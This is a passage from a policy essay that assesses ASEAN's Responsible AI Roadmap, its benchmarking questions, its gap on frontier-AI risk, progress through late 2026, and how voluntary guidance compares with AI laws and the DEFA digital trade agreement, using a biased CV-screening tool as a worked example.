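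Some questions are also very easy to pass. A country could get full marks for businesses having "any" responsible AI guidelines if one foreign company with a local office has published its principles. In the third pillar, nine of the ten questions give half marks for inconclusive evidence. An assessor who found nothing conclusive on those nine would give the country at least 13.5 points, enough to rate it as promising.

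Question 6 favours one side of a debate in Lim's earlier field. The imaginary country in the example got a third of its points for having no data or privacy law that contradicts its AI plans. A country with no privacy law would also get those points, while one with a strict localisation rule could lose them. Question 27 partly offsets this by awarding points for data protection, but under a different pillar.

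All 40 questions count equally. The project team explains that weights would oversimplify a complex subject, but counting every question equally is also a form of weighting, as it was in the Cloud Readiness Index. Three questions cover whether an AI industry association exists, has a responsible AI framework and carries out responsible AI measures, while two cover ways to detect and reduce bias.

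The method could still be useful as a checklist. A ministry that works through it might discover that nobody is responsible for assessing AI risks. Treating a high score as a sign of safety would require much more evidence, such as a comparison of countries' scores with records of AI failures. The Roadmap doesn't score any countries, because its stated aim is self-assessment by governments rather than ranking.

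Governments may also need outside help to use the method properly, although the brief criticised other frameworks for being too complicated for governments to use without consultants. In a note to the Roadmap, Access Partnership offers governments its own guidance on defining key terms, choosing whom to ask and checking the data.

### Risks from the most capable models

Chua and colleagues use "frontier AI" to mean models that can do a wide variety of tasks and at least match the most advanced systems of the day. None of the 40 questions is specifically about such models. One question covers AI in life-affecting decisions, with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars among the examples, and others cover risk assessment in general. The accompanying notes mention fraud and cyberattacks. A government could answer all 40 questions without considering whether it would recognise a model with dangerous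 abilities, or what it would do if a developer lost control of one.

Chua and colleagues call frontier AI a "blind spot" in the region's thinking. They can link some of the Roadmap's pillars to it, but they find that the document leaves out catastrophic risk altogether, by which they mean unlikely but extreme events such as human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. They drew on desk research and six roundtables held between September 2024 and March 2025, with over 30 panellists and more than 1,000 participants. AI Safety Asia was founded to promote AI safety, so it had a reason to look for this gap, but the Roadmap's questions and action titles support the criticism.

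They rate preparing for frontier AI as urgent and important, but catastrophic risk as less urgent, because many governments in the region still lack basic capacity. Myanmar, for example, is in a civil war, and Timor-Leste is still building basic infrastructure. In a survey held alongside the roundtables, nearly 70% of participants wanted governments to prioritize societal risks, such as job losses and misinformation, over existential ones.

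They therefore propose that ASEAN take on most of the work through a special taskforce, which would follow developments in frontier AI, issue risk assessments and run planning exercises. After a review, the taskforce would close or merge into the Working Group unless members renewed it. This would spare small ministries from each hiring their own experts. But ASEAN can't act on a warning for its members. If criminals used a frontier model to attack hospitals in Manila, Philippine officials would have to respond, even though the model came from another continent. The Roadmap's national actions would be the natural place to prepare for this, and its plans for cybersecurity and risk monitoring could be extended to cover it.

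### What had happened by late 2026

The Roadmap came out in early 2025, about a year later than planned. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030* lists it as adopted on 5 March 2025. However, Chua and colleagues, whose account runs to June, wrote that ASEAN had released it but not yet endorsed or implemented it. Their description is more specific, and a regulatory database may use "adopted" for any finished document.

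Most of the visible progress since then has been in regional institutions. In October 2025 ASEAN's members agreed to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network*. Its secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers’ Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030*. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), writes in *ASEAN’s 2045 Vision, Powered by Technology Transformation* that the Roadmap's implementation "is being institutionalised" through the network. That suggests ASEAN now treats the Roadmap as its own policy, though he doesn't name any completed action.

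In January 2026, the region's digital ministers called for closer alignment of AI policies, led by the Working Group, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration*. Singapore plans to pursue the same goal when it chairs ASEAN, according to Goh's *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (2026). One of the Roadmap's actions is to keep the document in line with DEFA, the regional digital trade pact. Member states signed the pact in November 2026, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026).

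Some other work matches the Roadmap but may not result from it. Xinhua's *ASEAN civil service chiefs commit to AI, innovation for better public services* (2026) reports that the heads of ASEAN's civil services pledged in August 2026 to improve officials' AI skills. Improving those skills is also the first of the eight priorities. The AI Ready ASEAN programme aims to train 5.5 million people in AI and digital skills, but it is a partnership between the ASEAN Foundation and Google's charitable arm.

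There are fewer results at national level. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) point out in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that adopting ASEAN's guidelines depends on each state's discretion and capacity. No government appears to have published a score from the 40 questions. Governments can also use other tools. According to Chua and colleagues, seven ASEAN members had used or begun UNESCO's readiness assessment by mid-2025. The OECD has since held workshops in Bangkok on its own AI policy toolkit. Russo, O'Connor, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) report in *From dialogue to delivery* that officials there wanted help with setting priorities and coordinating ministries. The Access Partnership team had identified much the same problems almost three years earlier.

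The US government froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed USAID that July, after the Roadmap had been released. The closure removed the most obvious source of money for helping governments assess themselves and carry out the Roadmap's actions. Chua and colleagues warned that the cuts put future digital projects between ASEAN and the United States in doubt. Japan and the United Kingdom still support the OECD's work in the region, but they are paying for a different toolkit. The slow progress may have more to do with ASEAN's voluntary approach than with the loss of US money, since governments were never obliged to use the Roadmap.

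## Voluntary guidance, AI laws and digital trade agreements

In *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia*, the Access Partnership team argues that "top-down, normative approaches seldom deliver results" in the region because countries differ too much in money, institutions, technical capacity and political priorities. A rule that every AI system must pass an independent test, for example, needs testers and a regulator who can understand their reports. Laos may have neither, though Singapore has both. The team therefore wanted each country to move at its own pace, using voluntary frameworks, standards and certifications.

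The team bases this claim on its discussions with AI experts in the region, which are thin evidence about what works. But incomes do vary far more within ASEAN than within the EU. Singapore's income per person is more than 50 times Myanmar's, while the richest EU country's is about eight times the poorest's. The EU also has a parliament, a court and a large budget for helping its poorer members, and ASEAN has nothing on that scale.

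However, this is an argument only against one rule for the whole region. Each government could still pass a strict AI law that suits its own circumstances. The team doesn't object to such laws, and the first pillar of its benchmarking framework covers national AI laws.

The team also advised ASEAN to "carve its own path" while following developments elsewhere, including the EU's AI Act. The Act matters in Southeast Asia because it can apply to a company outside the EU if someone uses its AI system's output inside the EU. A firm in Manila that uses AI to score job applications for a shop in Paris may have to comply.

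Access Partnership's *AI Governance in Southeast Asia*, an unsigned essay that seems to date from late 2023, is blunter about the politics. It describes Southeast Asian officials as wary of "hegemonic" approaches from the EU, the US and China, and predicts that they will take from each what suits their economies. EU officials had toured the region in July 2023 to promote the AI Act, but the draft ASEAN Guide still had no category of banned AI. Meta, IBM and Google had reportedly given input on the draft. The essay presents this business-friendly approach as a practical choice, though a consultancy with technology companies among its clients might be expected to favour it.

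Lim's own view of the contrast is harder to determine. The brief is a joint work, and the essay lists Jonathan Gonzalez and Li Xing as its contacts. In May 2025 she moderated a panel on the subject, with speakers from organisations including Mastercard, the Future of Privacy Forum and the Tony Blair Institute. The programme, Informa Connect's *East Meets West on AI Regulation, Ethics and Safety* (2025), lists the differences between EU rules and Asia's "evolving regulatory landscape" as a topic, but this does not show what she thinks of them.

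### One hiring tool under different rules

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that scores CVs and rejects the bottom half. The software marks applicants down for gaps in employment, so it rejects many women who took time off to raise children. Nobody intended this. The table shows the main rules that would apply.

| Rules | What the vendor and the supermarket must do | What can follow a breach |
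|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Guide | Nothing. The Guide advises them to assess the risks, check for unfair treatment and decide how closely people should supervise the software. | No penalty, unless they have also broken a national law |
| EU AI Act | The vendor must manage risks, check its data, document the system and make human oversight possible. The supermarket must have competent staff oversee the software, and must tell applicants about it. | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
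| US federal law | There are no specific duties for AI. The supermarket may not use a selection method that disproportionately excludes women unless the method is job-related and necessary. | An applicant can sue, and a court can order back pay or a job offer |
| New York City law | The supermarket must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants at least ten business days in advance. | A fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones |

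The EU's duties for hiring tools may not apply yet. The Act set a start date of August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to job interviews.

Even when the duties apply, any fine will go to the state and not to the women the software rejected. They will be able to complain to a regulator and ask the supermarket to explain the software's role in the decision. For compensation, they would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

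In the United States, much depends on whether the applicant sues. An executive order from April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of unintended discrimination, but private lawsuits can continue. Vendors may be at risk too. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over bring a collective claim against Workday, which makes hiring software. Some states have their own rules. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has required employers that use AI in hiring to tell applicants, and has banned uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect.

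New York City's law is binding but weak. It requires an audit but doesn't stop an employer from using software that does badly in one. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may have decided that the law didn't cover their software, a judgment it leaves largely to employers.

### AI laws in South Korea, Japan and Vietnam

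South Korea, Japan and Vietnam all have AI laws, so the contrast between Western laws and Asian guidance is too simple. These laws differ from each other about as much as the EU's approach differs from ASEAN's.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest of the three to the EU's. It classes AI used in hiring as "high-impact", so the supermarket and its vendor would have to manage risks, arrange human supervision and tell people about the AI in advance. However, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about USD 20,000), which a large retailer might hardly notice, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

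Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act imposes no fines. It set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and calls on companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and give the companies guidance. Although the Act is a law, it would work much like the ASEAN Guide for the supermarket.

Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. It sorts systems by risk and requires providers to assess high-risk ones before use. The government decides which systems are on the high-risk list, so the supermarket would have to check whether its software was included. Companies that break the law may face penalties and have to pay compensation. Systems already in use have until at least March 2027 to comply.

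Vietnam is the hardest case to reconcile with a single ASEAN approach, because it is an ASEAN member and had agreed to the voluntary Guide. Its decision fits the team's view that countries in the region will go their own way, and the essay's prediction that they would borrow from several models. But it also shows that a middle-income country in Southeast Asia may want binding rules on AI. Although ASEAN's documents are voluntary, Feliren (2026) tells companies in *AI rules in South-east Asia* that they already have mandatory obligations under data protection laws, new AI regulations and rules for particular industries.

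### Harm without a remedy

The main objection to voluntary guidance is that it doesn't help people after something has gone wrong. A woman rejected by the supermarket's software can't bring a claim under the ASEAN Guide, and she may never learn that software made the decision. The team writes in its introduction that governments should build an environment in which AI "cannot cause harm". No law could guarantee that, but guidance that companies are free to ignore is especially unlikely to achieve it.

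One reply is that other laws still apply. The Philippines' Data Privacy Act gives people a right to compensation for damage from inaccurate or unauthorised use of their personal data. Singapore passed a law against workplace discrimination in 2025, due to take effect in 2027. Another reply is that an AI law achieves little if nobody enforces it, as in New York. A ministry with three technical specialists might do more good by helping companies test their software than by writing rules it can't enforce.

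These replies are more convincing for some duties than for others. Checking a vendor's technical documents takes expertise that many governments in the region lack, so the team's argument about capacity is strong there. Requiring employers to tell applicants about the software, and giving applicants somewhere to complain, is much cheaper. Existing laws are also less useful without a duty to tell applicants, since people rarely sue over a decision they don't know a machine made. Even a government with little money could reasonably make disclosure and a complaints channel compulsory and leave the rest voluntary for now.

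### How trade agreements bind governments

ASEAN guidance is voluntary, but a trade agreement creates obligations that other governments can enforce. For example, a country might require supermarkets to keep all staff records on local servers, causing a Singapore cloud company to lose customers. If the country's treaty with Singapore bans such rules, Singapore can ask for talks and then, under many treaties, take the dispute to a panel. If the panel finds a breach and the country keeps the rule, Singapore can usually withdraw trade benefits.

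Tech for Good Institute's *Unveiling the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* mentions a joint EU–ASEAN guide to model contract clauses, which helps companies negotiate contracts for sending data abroad. But voluntary tools like this can't help if a country's law forbids the transfer, because a contract between two companies can't override the law.

How much a treaty achieves depends on its exceptions. Mishra and Palacio Valencia (2023), in *Digital services and digital trade in the Asia pacific*, compare four agreements, three of which illustrate the range:

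- **The ASEAN Agreement on Electronic Commerce (2019)** says that members won't require each other's companies to use local servers, but makes this subject to their own laws and regulations. A government can therefore get round the commitment by passing a law.
- **The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP)**, which links ASEAN countries with China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, bars governments from blocking business data transfers. However, each government decides for itself whether a restriction is necessary for a legitimate public policy.
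- **The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)**, whose members include Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, allows restrictions only if they go no further than their purpose requires. A panel can judge whether they do.

Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), reads the RCEP exception as allowing effectively any measure that a government considers necessary. This reading is slightly too strong, because RCEP also forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised barriers to trade. These limits may make little difference in practice, since RCEP's formal dispute procedure doesn't cover its chapter on electronic commerce.

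Some treaties also leave out certain categories of data. The ASEAN agreement with Australia and New Zealand has articles on data transfers and server locations. But according to DFAT's *Chapter 10 Electronic Commerce*, the chapter mostly excludes information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf, so it probably wouldn't affect a ban on storing tax records abroad.

The OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation* reports that localisation measures are becoming more common and more restrictive across ASEAN, and names Indonesia and Vietnam as countries that could adopt milder ones. Governments in the region were already bound by the 2019 agreement and RCEP at the time, so treaties with such wide exceptions don't seem to have restrained them much.

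### What DEFA changes

ASEAN's members signed DEFA in Manila on 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiations. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that the pact is legally binding and will replace the 2019 agreement. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI.

Policymakers think it could help lift the region's digital economy to as much as USD 2 trillion by 2030, about double the level expected on current trends, according to Ranosa-Joshi (2026) in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*. But Cepeda cites an industry forecast of USD 368 billion for 2026 and just over USD 1 trillion by 2035. Unless the two sources measure different things, the official figure looks very optimistic.

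The signed text doesn't appear to be public yet, so the best evidence of its contents comes from officials and from predictions made before the signing. In *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, published in June 2026, techUK expected a ban on "unnecessary" data localisation and a system for recognising other members' data protection laws. Indonesia and Vietnam could keep almost any rule they have if each government decides what is necessary, as in RCEP, but they might have to drop some if a panel decides, as in the CPTPP. JETRO predicted in 2025 that DEFA would follow RCEP.

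The pact also lets members move at different speeds. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that countries that are ready could open up data flows in particular sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Others could join later. This is close to the brief's argument against uniform rules, applied to a binding treaty. This flexibility probably made agreement possible, but it may also let the countries with the strictest localisation rules change them last.

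DEFA will probably do less for AI governance than for data flows. *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market* (Nuval, 2026) lists the expected areas of cooperation, and the entry on AI is about using it to encourage innovation. An earlier pact, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Singapore, Chile and New Zealand, says only that its members "shall endeavour" to promote AI governance frameworks. If DEFA has similar wording, it would be very hard to show that a government had broken it. The woman the supermarket rejected would still have no claim under DEFA, because it binds governments, not employers.

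A trade agreement can make AI harder to regulate. The CPTPP stops governments from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of allowing its sale. This protects companies from having their work copied. But ERIA's *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* points out that regulators may need to examine code to find bias in automated decisions, which is the problem with the supermarket's software. Some newer agreements make an exception for investigations by regulators and courts, and DEFA would need one too if it restricts access to code.

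Civil society groups raised this issue before the signing. Foundation for Media Alternatives' *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement* lists the power to audit source code and algorithms among the things the groups wanted governments to keep. In a joint letter in October 2025, they also complained that they couldn't see the drafts. Liang's *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* (2026) reports that groups were still asking for the text in September 2026. Governments usually keep trade negotiations confidential so that they can make concessions without facing pressure at home. As a result, the public couldn't read the binding treaty, even though the project team held workshops across the region on the Roadmap, which governments can ignore.

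DEFA is due to take effect 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027, though some members may take longer. In March 2026 a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that each country would have to approve the text through its domestic process, and that the Philippines would have to ratify it.
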